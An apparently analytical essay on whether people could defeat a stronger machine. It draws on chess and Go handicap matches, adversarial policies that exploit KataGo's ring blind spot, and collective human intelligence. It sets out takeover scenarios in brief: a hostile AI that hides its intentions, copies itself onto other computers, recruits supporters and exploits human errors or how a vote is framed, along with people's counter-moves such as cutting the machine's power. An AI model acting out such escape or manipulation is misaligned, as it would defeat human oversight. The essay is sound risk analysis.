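In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which it gave up its queen and the opponent gave up only a knight. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, when players had three minutes per game. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower limit, and for several days nobody won the prize.

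The only winner was Jeffery Xiong, an American grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700. He scored 20 to 14 overall, despite losing more games than he won on his first day. He said that playing many one-minute games against Leela at full queen odds had helped. The international master Felix Xie had the next best result, losing 25 to 32. Leela performed at about 2600 on FIDE's scales.

Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. With three minutes plus one second a move, a person has about three and a half seconds for each of them. Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that blitz proves nothing because people make simple oversights at that speed, and asked for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman answered that titled players rarely play long games for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. He agreed that Leela's performance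 rating would drop by several hundred points at longer time limits. The challenge therefore shows how well Leela plays against people in a hurry, not that a grandmaster with two hours would lose at queen-for-knight odds.

A second challenge opened on 21 March 2026, with Leela starting each game without its two knights. Each player had three minutes for the whole game, with no time added per move. To win the prize, a player needed ten wins and a positive overall score. The organisers thought only someone as strong as the world's best blitz players was likely to do it.

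*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of Leela's public games at many handicaps, concludes that the online results probably overstate Leela's strength. It suggests that people who start winning stop or move to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing stay interested. Many also copy Leela's quick pace, although they don't have to. Jerusalem had prizes and a fixed schedule, so its 31 games are better evidence than the much larger number of casual ones.

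### Why Leela does so well

Ordinary engines are far less successful than engines trained for odds games when both give the same odds. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) compares two programs that each played grandmasters after giving up a knight. Komodo Dragon, a conventional engine, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 over three matches, a score of 33 per cent. A version of Leela trained for odds games won 14, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, a score of 83 per cent. If the grandmasters were equally strong, the difference between these scores corresponds to 400 points under the Elo formula. However, Leela's score comes from an unofficial match against a single opponent.

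Leela's results show the same change. In March 2024 the Czech grandmaster David Navara beat its ordinary version 7–3 at knight odds in fast games. After the switch to odds training, Leela beat the American grandmaster Awonder Liang 9.5–4.5, also in fast games. The following January it lost 4.5–3.5 to Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old former US champion who had an hour a game plus 30 seconds a move. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports that Benjamin won the first two games by keeping the pawns locked together, which engines have long handled badly.

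Ordinary engines do worse because they assume that the opponent will find the best reply, which is sensible in an even game. But suppose an engine is a queen down and has two possible moves. A quiet move gives it a 5 per cent chance of saving the game. A trap loses immediately to one correct reply, but human opponents miss that reply 40 per cent of the time. An ordinary engine values the trap at zero and plays the quiet move, while an engine that allows for human mistakes values the trap at 40 per cent and plays it.

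Searching deeper can make an ordinary engine worse at odds games, because it finds refutations of more of the traps it could set. Joshi (2025) tested this in *Search-contempt* with Leela playing without its queen against a fixed opponent. He compared the usual search with his own, which explores the opponent's replies normally at first but stops updating their probabilities after a set number of visits. It then assumes the opponent will keep choosing replies with those probabilities, including mistakes, while it searches deeper for its own best moves.

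| Positions searched per move | Wins with the usual search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the usual search, extra computing power stopped helping somewhere after 800 positions and then made play worse, but it kept helping with Joshi's search. Switching to Joshi's search added about 150 rating points in online games against people.

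Training also matters. Volunteers take a strong Leela network and have it play 100,000 to 500,000 games with pieces missing against networks trained to imitate human players. The odds network learns which positions people tend to misjudge. Kaufman also writes the odds network's opening book and tests each new version against human-like opponents. Ordinary Leela networks had trouble with the starting positions themselves, and when the bishops were missing, they evaluated some positions as if the bishops were still on the board.

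Leela's gains come from predicting its opponents' mistakes, not from being better at chess in general. Its model of human play is an average over many people, so a version trained on one person's past games might be even harder for that person to beat.

### An amateur against Stockfish

Before these specialised versions existed, the pseudonymous blogger titotal ran a small experiment by playing Stockfish 14 himself. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, he estimated his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549. The Elo formula would give him about one chance in 1.3 million in an even game.

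With an extra queen, he won nine games out of ten. He avoided blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. He started with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30 on the usual scale, a 30 per cent lead. Once the knights and bishops had been exchanged, he led 27 to 18, or by 50 per cent, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left for setting traps. When Stockfish gave up two bishops instead of the queen, he won two games and lost two. An even score means, by the formula, that the bishops made up for about 2,450 rating points, but four games is a very small sample. At rook odds, he needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win once. At knight odds, he lost every game.

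The AI safety educator Robert Miles had compared humanity's chances against a superior machine to an amateur's chances against a grandmaster. titotal replied that an amateur can beat a grandmaster, or even Stockfish, with an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have a similarly large advantage in resources. He concluded that some imbalances will always be too great for any amount of intelligence to overcome.

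titotal's result with an extra queen looks much less reassuring when compared with Leela's estimated strength. The project's early estimate of Leela's rating at queen odds was 2000 to 2700, depending on the time limit. titotal's Lichess rating in slower online games was 1600. If the ratings are on the same scale, the formula gives him a score of about 9 per cent even at the bottom of Leela's range, with the same extra queen that won him 90 per cent of his games against Stockfish. Stockfish is at least as strong as Leela in ordinary chess, but it had no preparation for playing at odds. titotal suspected that a human grandmaster might do better than Stockfish at rook odds, by choosing traps that an amateur would find difficult.

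His post also gives evidence that people need skill to use a head start. As a child, he often lost to his father even when his father played without a queen. He quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Beginners lose pieces so often that one extra knight rarely decides the game.

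But even beginners can win with a big enough head start. One commenter on the analysis of Leela's public games had played only about fifteen ordinary games in their life, and beat Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. Leela had only its queen, rooks and pawns left, so each exchange removed much of its remaining strength.

### Extra stones in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the top-ranked human player, received two stones in a three-game match against KataGo, which is generally considered the strongest Go program. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* values the two stones at about 18 points of territory.

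Shin lost the first game. His estimated chance of winning was above 99 per cent before a mistake in one corner let KataGo take control, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts had thought even one win would be a success, and some had suggested he might need six stones. Shin said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of consistently beating KataGo with two stones.

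The time limits heavily favoured Shin. He had five hours a game, then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move throughout, according to a Chinese match report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. In the second game, Shin started a large fight only after checking that he had enough time left to work it out, and he said he would not have made the move otherwise.

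Shin also kept the game simple where he could. He opened the second game with the AlphaGo joseki, a known sequence of more than 50 moves that AlphaGo made popular. It settled a quarter of the board, leaving KataGo less room to create complications. Shin had no machine help during play, but his skill owed a good deal to machines. He had spent months studying KataGo, and the professional and commentator Park Jung-sang thought that without ten years of training with AI, human players would have found it difficult to win even with a three-stone head start.

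A player with a large enough head start can win without thinking better than the opponent. Broadcasters' estimates put Shin about 18.5 points ahead before his first move. Judging by the final margins, KataGo gained about 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third, so it outplayed him in both games that he won.

In faster and less formal games, two stones are usually too few. According to Lantz's *go lives*, the program FineArt wins about 90 per cent of its online games when it gives professionals two stones and each side has a minute a move. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that Shin had never beaten a program of KataGo's strength in practice with two stones.

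In April 2026 seven Korean professionals tested larger handicaps against another program, with five minutes each and then 30 seconds a move. According to Startup Recipe (2026), the organisers changed the handicap by one stone after each result. According to a count by the forum member xela in *Code Name*, the professionals lost the one game with three stones on time, won the one with four, won one of three with five, and won both with six. Seven games by different players can't establish the exact handicap needed, but they suggest that at this speed a typical professional needs more than the two stones that were enough for Shin.

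Shin noticed that KataGo didn't take desperate risks even when it was behind. Ordinary chess engines behave similarly when they give odds. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* attributes part of KataGo's popularity to its ability to play handicap games, so it was better prepared than Stockfish. Even so, two stones might not have been enough for Shin against a Go program trained, like Leela, against human-like opponents.

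### How far the comparison carries

Odds games support titotal's central claim. At every level of skill, some head start seems to be enough to win, and a machine that plays far better than any person can still lose from a bad enough position. This is a good reply to the claim that superior intelligence must win from any starting position.

Estimating the necessary head start in advance is much harder. Someone who had watched only Stockfish in titotal's games would have wrongly concluded that an extra queen makes an amateur safe against Leela too. The difference between the two programs doesn't show up in their ordinary ratings. A superintelligence that had learned from a vast record of human behaviour might be more like Leela than Stockfish in this respect. To judge whether their advantage was large enough, people would need to know how well the machine understood them, as well as how clever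 it was in general.

Chess is also a closed game, in which players cannot invent new pieces, hide the ones they have, win over their opponent's or bring in more from outside. A machine in a real conflict might earn money, recruit supporters or copy itself onto other computers, so an early disadvantage might not last. titotal acknowledges most of these differences and thinks they favour the more intelligent side, but he adds that people could start with a far larger advantage than any chess handicap, including all the world's armed forces and the electricity supply that the machine needs.

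Turn-taking also helps people by giving them time to think. In Jerusalem a player could think for twenty minutes while Leela waited, and Shin's opponent even had to stop calculating. Thinking time was worth about 500 rating points in chess because the rules guaranteed it. Outside a game, a fast machine would not have to wait, and people might have to make every decision at something like blitz speed.

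People in these contests also had many chances to learn. titotal lost or drew about fifty games before he won with an extra rook, Xiong had a losing first day, and Shin lost his first game. Each of them knew from the start that they were in a contest and how large the handicap was. If a hostile machine could hide its intentions, people might not know they needed to use their advantage until it had shrunk.

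How people won may be more useful to know than the exact handicaps. titotal exchanged pieces, the winners in Jerusalem simplified into endgames, and Shin settled a quarter of the board as early as he could. They all used their lead to leave the stronger player fewer choices. In a real conflict, cutting off a machine's power would be a similar move, if people still controlled the supply and acted before the machine could find another.

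## Can people win by finding a machine's weakness?

Shin Jin-seo needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo in 2026. Three years earlier, Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur far weaker than Shin, had beaten a version of KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start. He used an adversarial strategy, a way of playing that is weak in general but exploits a specific fault in one opponent.

### How a program learned to beat KataGo

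Pelrine learned the strategy from another program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained that program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that looks ahead from the current position. The search proceeds in steps called "visits", and more visits per move make KataGo stronger.

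KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could run any position through that network but had no access to the numbers inside. Since the attacker began with random moves, it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever it was winning often enough.

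The attacker first won by exploiting the scoring rules. A Go game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, a player can lose territory because of a few stray enemy stones, even if human players would agree the territory is theirs. The attacker got KataGo to pass while such stones were still on the board. When KataGo's network played without search, the attacker won 99.9 per cent of games this way. After its last move, the network typically predicted a win by about 134 points when it was about to lose by 86. The trick stopped working when KataGo used as few as 32 search visits a move. The researchers also added a rule against passing too early, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

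When they trained an attacker against this patched version, it found a much more serious fault. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring if it reacted in time, but its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

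This attacker won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits a move, a setting much stronger than any human player. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour a move on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. More search corrected some mistakes. In eight of ten positions where KataGo had played a move that lost a won game, half a million visits were enough to find a good move. But in five harder positions, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

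The attacker is very bad at ordinary Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points and again by 65.5. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and reached only a beginner's rank. So a novice can beat the attacker, which beats KataGo, which beats the world's best players. Elo ratings can't represent this circle because they give each player a single number.

### Beating the programs by hand

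Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied records of the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He built a small group, drew the program into surrounding it, and closed in from outside on the ring of stones the program had formed. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on the KGS Go server. In the remaining game he captured the ring but lost on points. He also won after giving the program handicaps of three, five and nine stones. He beat KataGo and another top program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits a move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other players later used the same strategy against several more programs.

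Pelrine called the method "not completely trivial" but "not super-difficult", as Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports. Finding the method was much harder. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts used it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the fault before. Their attacking AI found it after more than a million games, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Pelrine's wins therefore don't count as unaided, even in the loose sense, because an AI found the method he used.

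### Attempts to repair the fault

The fault looked easy to fix, since people can easily explain to a novice how to avoid it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences and trained new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already tried the simplest defence. From December 2022 he had KataGo begin a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions containing rings. He added more as people online found new arrangements that also fooled the program. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game, but with further training it learned to build slightly different rings and began winning again.

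For the next defence, the researchers spent nine rounds training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and then training the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. Each new version of KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen, but a ring with a different shape could still defeat it. People hardly notice the differences between these shapes and find them all about equally easy to defend against.

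For the last defence, the researchers replaced the network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this caused its errors with large groups. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of a strong professional, but still evaluated rings incorrectly. In one position on a small board, it gave White an 80 per cent chance when Black was winning. When the researchers changed a single stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2 per cent, which was about right.

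| Defence tested by Tseng and colleagues | Visits per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. One attacker won 81 per cent of its games against the version from the arms race when KataGo's search was limited to 512 visits per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Another attacker found an unrelated fault. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recovering. This attack also worked much less well when KataGo searched more.

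Pelrine also beat some of the defended programs by hand. Against the December 2023 version, he needed more than 20 attempts to make one kind of ring work at 512 visits. In the game he won, his final move against the ring also had another natural purpose, which may have kept KataGo from detecting the danger. The attacking program he was copying didn't seem to use this device, so he had apparently added it himself. With a larger ring, he succeeded on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The vision transformer was the easiest to beat. He could exploit the two-stone fault only when KataGo did almost no search.

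Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never correct its misjudgement of rings. Their transformer became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it became stronger at ordinary Go. Still, they think a program could become fully resistant if it trained against enough different attacks. In the arms race, finding those attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. Later research has looked for methods that need less computing power. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one called MADRID, which searches for varied situations that a program handles badly, without training an attacker.

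### Weaknesses that people found themselves

Chess players found faults in early programs without machine help. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the deciding match in 1978 against Chess 4.7, one of the best programs of its time, by 3.5 to 1.5. He mostly made quiet moves and waited for the program to weaken its own position. He lost only the game in which he chose a sharp opening. In 1989 he played Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, and lost all four games.

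Locked pawns caused programs trouble for longer. When the pawns block one another, a winning plan can take twenty moves to have any effect, and the programs couldn't search that far ahead. Garry Kasparov won a game this way in 2003 against X3D Fritz, which moved its pieces back and forth while he prepared his attack. The match ended 2–2. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the leading engine, in a blitz game of 271 moves. Rybka had more material and rated its position as winning, so it ruined that position to avoid the draw that would have followed fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

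These players knew roughly how the programs worked. A program that counts material and looks only a few moves ahead will predictably misjudge a slow attack, so a strong player could work out the weakness. Nobody could have deduced the ring fault this way, because KataGo's judgement comes from millions of numbers that no one can interpret. Chess engines later searched much deeper and used neural networks to judge positions, which removed most of the old weaknesses. Joel Benjamin won with locked pawns in 2025, but he also had an extra knight.

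The largest public attempt to find a machine's faults by hand took place in 2019. It involved Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other's base. The AI company OpenAI had built a team of programs, called OpenAI Five, to play it. Professionals beat OpenAI Five twice in August 2018, and an earlier human team had often escaped from it by making its characters invisible, according to PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*. OpenAI kept training the programs, and OpenAI (2019) reported that by April 2019 the new version won 99.9 per cent of its games against the 2018 one, although the games used updated rules that favoured the new version.

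That month OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, in both games of a match. OG had picked heroes to exploit the AI's supposed difficulty with early ambushes and random events, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. The match allowed only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes and banned some items, so OG couldn't use everything they knew.

OpenAI then let anyone play against the program for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, and that 29 of the teams won a total of 42 games. OpenAI counted the 3,140 abandoned games as its own wins. Human teams won about 1 per cent of the completed games.

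The people who beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot in public matches were mostly excellent players. The first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, and went to Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. The machine-learning researcher Irpan (2019) had written after the OG match that, with enough ordinary teams trying, some would "have to win eventually". Irpan had in mind players rated 3,000, but the 115 people who beat the bot had an average rating of 6,500.

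Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the players had pooled their knowledge of the program's weaknesses and found no easy exploit. He had an interest in saying so, but the results support him. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team did win ten games, which is hard to explain by luck and suggests that they had found something repeatable. OpenAI retired the program afterwards, so nobody learned whether more training would have stopped them. Four days of human play also can't show that a program has no serious faults, since people played KataGo for three years before a serious fault was found.

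### Would a superintelligence have faults people could use?

KataGo's skill did not protect it from a plan that an amateur could follow. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been one of the easiest places to build a program without such faults, because an attacker has a limited number of legal moves and the program spends its whole training facing an opponent that is trying to beat it. They expect building one to be harder in the real world. If they are right, a superintelligence would also have faults, because it would meet far more kinds of situation than its training could cover.

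One objection is that KataGo's network stayed fixed during the contest and it remembered nothing between games, so Pelrine could beat it 14 times in the same way. A human professional who lost a ring of stones would watch for the next one. Working out why it lost is an intellectual task, so a machine that kept losing to the same trick would hardly count as a superintelligence. A superintelligence could also look for its own faults in advance. Nine rounds of looking for faults were not enough for KataGo, but it could not study its own design or think of new ways to test itself.

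This is a strong argument against relying on the same trick twice. It is a weaker argument against relying on a single surprise, because a machine has to detect a problem before it can adapt. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed high until the ring was almost captured. If one surprise could decide a conflict, the machine would learn from it too late.

People would then have to succeed on the first attempt, which rarely happened in these contests. Pelrine had game records to study and could fail more than 20 times against a defended KataGo without consequence. The Dota players lost hundreds of games before anyone won, and the attacking program played over a million. In a real conflict, people might get no practice games, and each failed attempt would show the machine what they were trying to do.

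People might practise beforehand on a related system, since attacks can carry over from one program to another. Without further training, the attacker trained on KataGo won 6 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against another strong program, ELF OpenGo. Pelrine did much better by hand. But Wang and colleagues found that an attack trained on an early version of KataGo worked poorly against later, stronger versions. People who practised on a superintelligence's weaker predecessor might learn to exploit a fault that the superintelligence no longer had.

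A superintelligence could search for people's faults too, as Leela already does in a small way when it plays at odds.

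## Could many people thinking together make up the difference?

Most of the people in these contests played alone. One person's mistake does less harm when colleagues who think differently can catch it, and people facing a superintelligence could pool the thinking of millions. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the everyday examples of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one, and a hospital, which can treat more kinds of illness than any one member of its staff. It also suggests that a quiz team might answer more questions than its best member could. Adding therapists only increases the number of patients seen, since each patient still receives one therapist's judgement. The quiz team gives better answers because its members know different things, and that kind of improvement is closer to what people would need against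 a cleverer opponent.

### When a majority is right more often than its members

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a vote beats a single judge. Suppose an odd number of voters, n, choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

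where the sum runs over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Take three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time. All three are right 21.6 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent of the time, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such voters the figure rises to about 98 per cent.

If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same formula puts the chance that the majority of 101 voters is right at about 2 per cent, and each extra pair of voters lowers it further. A large vote therefore helps only on questions that most people would get right on their own.

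Condorcet's result also depends on the voters making their mistakes independently. Suppose each voter is right 70 per cent of the time on three questions in four, but only 30 per cent of the time on the fourth, which contains a trap. Each voter still averages 60 per cent. But the majority of 101 voters will get almost every ordinary question right and almost every trap question wrong, so it will be right 75 per cent of the time instead of 98, and a majority of a million voters would do no better.

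Averaging people's estimates has the same weakness. In 1906 the scientist Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox at a country fair, and the middle guess was within 1 per cent of the truth. Averaging works when some people guess too high and others too low, so that their errors cancel. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.2, where 1 means identical errors, the average of a million guesses is only about as accurate as the average of five independent ones.

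An opponent that understood people could deliberately create situations that most of them would get wrong. The chess engine Leela already wins odds games by steering towards positions that people tend to misjudge. Against a machine with that skill, most people might be wrong about the questions that mattered, and voting would then only make them more confident in the wrong answer.

### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

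Anita Woolley and colleagues tried to measure the intelligence of groups in "Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups" (2010). They put 699 people into groups of two to five and had them solve puzzles, brainstorm, make moral judgements and negotiate. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others, much as individuals do on intelligence tests. In the first of their two studies, a single factor explained 43 per cent of the variation between groups. That factor was a better predictor of how well a group would play draughts against a computer than the members' own test scores were. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions and shared the talking evenly.

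Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got a very different result in 2017, in three studies with 312 people. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between their groups, and how evenly members shared the talking made no difference. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the earlier data and found only weak support for a single factor behind group performance. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied in 2021 with data from 1,356 groups. They found the factor again, and the way members worked together predicted a group's score on it better than members' individual skill did. Two of the original researchers took part in that analysis, so it isn't a fully independent check.

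If Bates and Gupta are right, the way to build a clever group is to recruit clever people, and organising them differently won't take the group far beyond what its members can already do. Better organisation could help somewhat if Woolley is right. Neither side tested whether a group can far surpass its best member, and experiments on a few people in a laboratory for an afternoon are weak evidence about what a million people could do in ten years.

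### Two games against the World

Chess offers a more direct comparison, because large crowds have twice played the strongest player of the day. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played White against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. A website showed them each of his moves, they voted on a reply, and the most popular one was played. Kasparov won after 62 moves over four months, at about a day for each side's move. He wrote afterwards that he had never put so much effort into any other game.

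The Week in Chess reports that a few rising young players, among them Irina Krush and Étienne Bacrot, dominated the crowd's analysis and made the game competitive, and that they used chess engines. At a key moment the voters didn't follow the best advice, and Kasparov went on to win. He had apparently been reading the public forum where his opponents discussed their plans, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks about how much a crowd adds.

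Magnus Carlsen played a much larger crowd on Chess.com in 2025. He also had White. The game used the freestyle format, which changes where the pieces on the back row start, as Xataka On's *Magnus Carlsen Is the Greatest Chess Player in History* explains, so memorised openings were of little use. Participants could discuss each position and had 24 hours to vote, according to Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*. After 46 days and 32 moves, the crowd of more than 143,000 forced a draw by repeating the position. Chess.com had predicted a different result, The Independent's *Epic 46-day chess match that pitted Magnus Carlsen against 143,000 people* notes. Carlsen told TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, that the crowd had played "very, very sound chess", though not the most enterprising.

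Chess.com's general rules forbid engine help, whereas the 1999 analysts used engines openly. But nobody could supervise 143,000 people at home for six weeks, and any one of them could have posted an engine's move in the discussion. The 2025 crowd may have had no machine help beyond the website itself, or it may have had better machine help than the 1999 crowd.

One draw is also weak evidence of strength. A player rated 200 points below Carlsen could expect to score 24 per cent against him, mostly from draws, and a side that only wants a draw can play safe. Even if the crowd was as good as Carlsen, it would be some 800 points below Stockfish. Both crowds played roughly at the level of the best individuals, and neither game is evidence that another million voters would have closed that gap.

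The voting probably helped less than one would expect from the number of voters. In a difficult position, most amateurs will prefer a natural-looking mistake to the best move, and a larger crowd makes that mistake more likely to win the vote. The 1999 crowd avoided this for as long as it listened to a handful of experts. It resembled a small team of strong analysts whose decisions had to pass a public vote.

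### Are firms and science already superhuman minds?

Some writers think superintelligence has been around for a long time. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, because they can do things that individuals can't. In *How to build a superintelligence*, MacIver (2018) writes that people have been able to build superintelligences for about 100,000 years, simply by forming groups. He complains that people form groups all the time but rarely design them, though he thinks they could easily be improved.

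The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related comparison between capitalism and the AI that people fear, since both pursue one goal and ignore everything else people value. Scott Alexander called this a good point in his Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), and added evolution and electoral politics to the list. The likeness proves little about intelligence, though, because evolution relentlessly optimizes for reproductive success without thinking.

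Alexander had objected more directly in an earlier essay, "Things That Are Not Superintelligences" (2015). He argued that an organisation can achieve far more than any of its members without being smarter than the smartest of them. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* develops a similar objection by looking at which tasks people can divide. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on different parts at once. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it would hardly have played better than its strongest player, and so would have lost to the world champion. The article argues that business strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that firms usually plan less well than their smartest employee.

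AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* compares firms with Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence and finds them closest to the collective kind. But no number of people could write an operating system in a minute. The article also suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably not have invented Einstein's theory of general relativity.

Science doesn't have to rely on average physicists like those in the thought experiment. A larger population will usually have a better best physicist, but the improvement is slow. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 10,000 people will on average be about 3.9 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Going from a million people to all eight billion would add only about 1.5 more. The bell curve may not hold so far from the average, but if it does, searching the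 whole world for talent would turn up someone only slightly more able than Einstein.

Markets look more like a superhuman mind in one narrow respect. A share price combines what thousands of traders know, and very few people can consistently make better predictions. Traders who are wrong lose money, which gives everyone a reason to correct the price. According to Arbital, nobody knows a comparable way to combine people's skill at strategy. Part of the reason must be that a forecast eventually proves right or wrong, but nobody finds out how rejected plans would have gone.

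Science has the best claim to being called a superintelligence, because over centuries it has explained things that no individual could have worked out alone. That label does not help people much against a superintelligent AI, though. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as exceeding what a whole research field could do in ten years, so a machine that met their definition would already have outperformed science at its own work.

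A commenter on AISafety.info's article thinks that ordinary people, if organised cleverly enough, could imitate a deeper mind or even a faster one. Imitating a deeper mind is possible in principle, since people could carry out any program by hand, though as hopelessly slowly as they would do Deep Blue's calculations. But no organisation could let them imitate a faster mind, because nobody can start a step that depends on an earlier one until the earlier one is finished.

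### What it costs to think together

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described the cost of such sequential steps in 1967. If a share s of a job has to happen in order and n workers can divide the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 5 per cent of the work must be done in sequence, a million workers finish just under 20 times as fast as one, so a plan that would take one person 20 years would still take them a year. If half the work must be done in sequence, they finish just under twice as fast.

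Real workers also have to talk to one another. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 10,000 people form nearly 50 million. Organisations cope by having managers pass on summaries, but the managers have to decide what to leave out before anyone knows what will matter. If a million people each wrote one page a day, someone reading nonstop at two minutes a page would need almost four years to read one day's pages.

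A large group is also bad at keeping secrets. If each of 1,000 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving a plan away, the chance that at least one will is 63 per cent. With 10,000 people it is practically certain. The managers of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, told most workers only what their own jobs required, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed the design to the Soviet Union. Dividing up knowledge also stops people from catching one another's mistakes, which was the main reason for having a group.

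Members of a group also usually want different things. Arbital gives the example of an executive who passes up a profit for the company because of the risk of personal legal trouble. It also notes that very few firms run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on how projects will turn out, and suggests the results may embarrass overconfident managers.

Even people who share an aim can reach opposite decisions from the same opinions, depending on how they vote. Suppose 100 officials must decide whether to cut the power to a suspicious AI. They agree to do it only if the AI is hostile, the cut would work and the country could bear the damage. Twenty of them doubt the first condition, a different twenty doubt the second and another twenty the third. If they vote on each condition separately, all three pass by 80 to 20 and they cut the power. If they vote once on whether all three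 conditions hold, the motion fails by 60 to 40. Anyone who could influence how the question is put, including the AI, could choose the result.

### Many people against many copies

People would still have advantages. There are eight billion of them, and many know things that nobody has written down, such as which valve in a water plant sticks or which official will answer the telephone at night. Their training, languages and habits of thought vary, so they are less likely to make the same errors. Their institutions can also preserve knowledge for a very long time. Astronomers still use Babylonian eclipse records from the eighth century BC to measure how the Earth's rotation has slowed.

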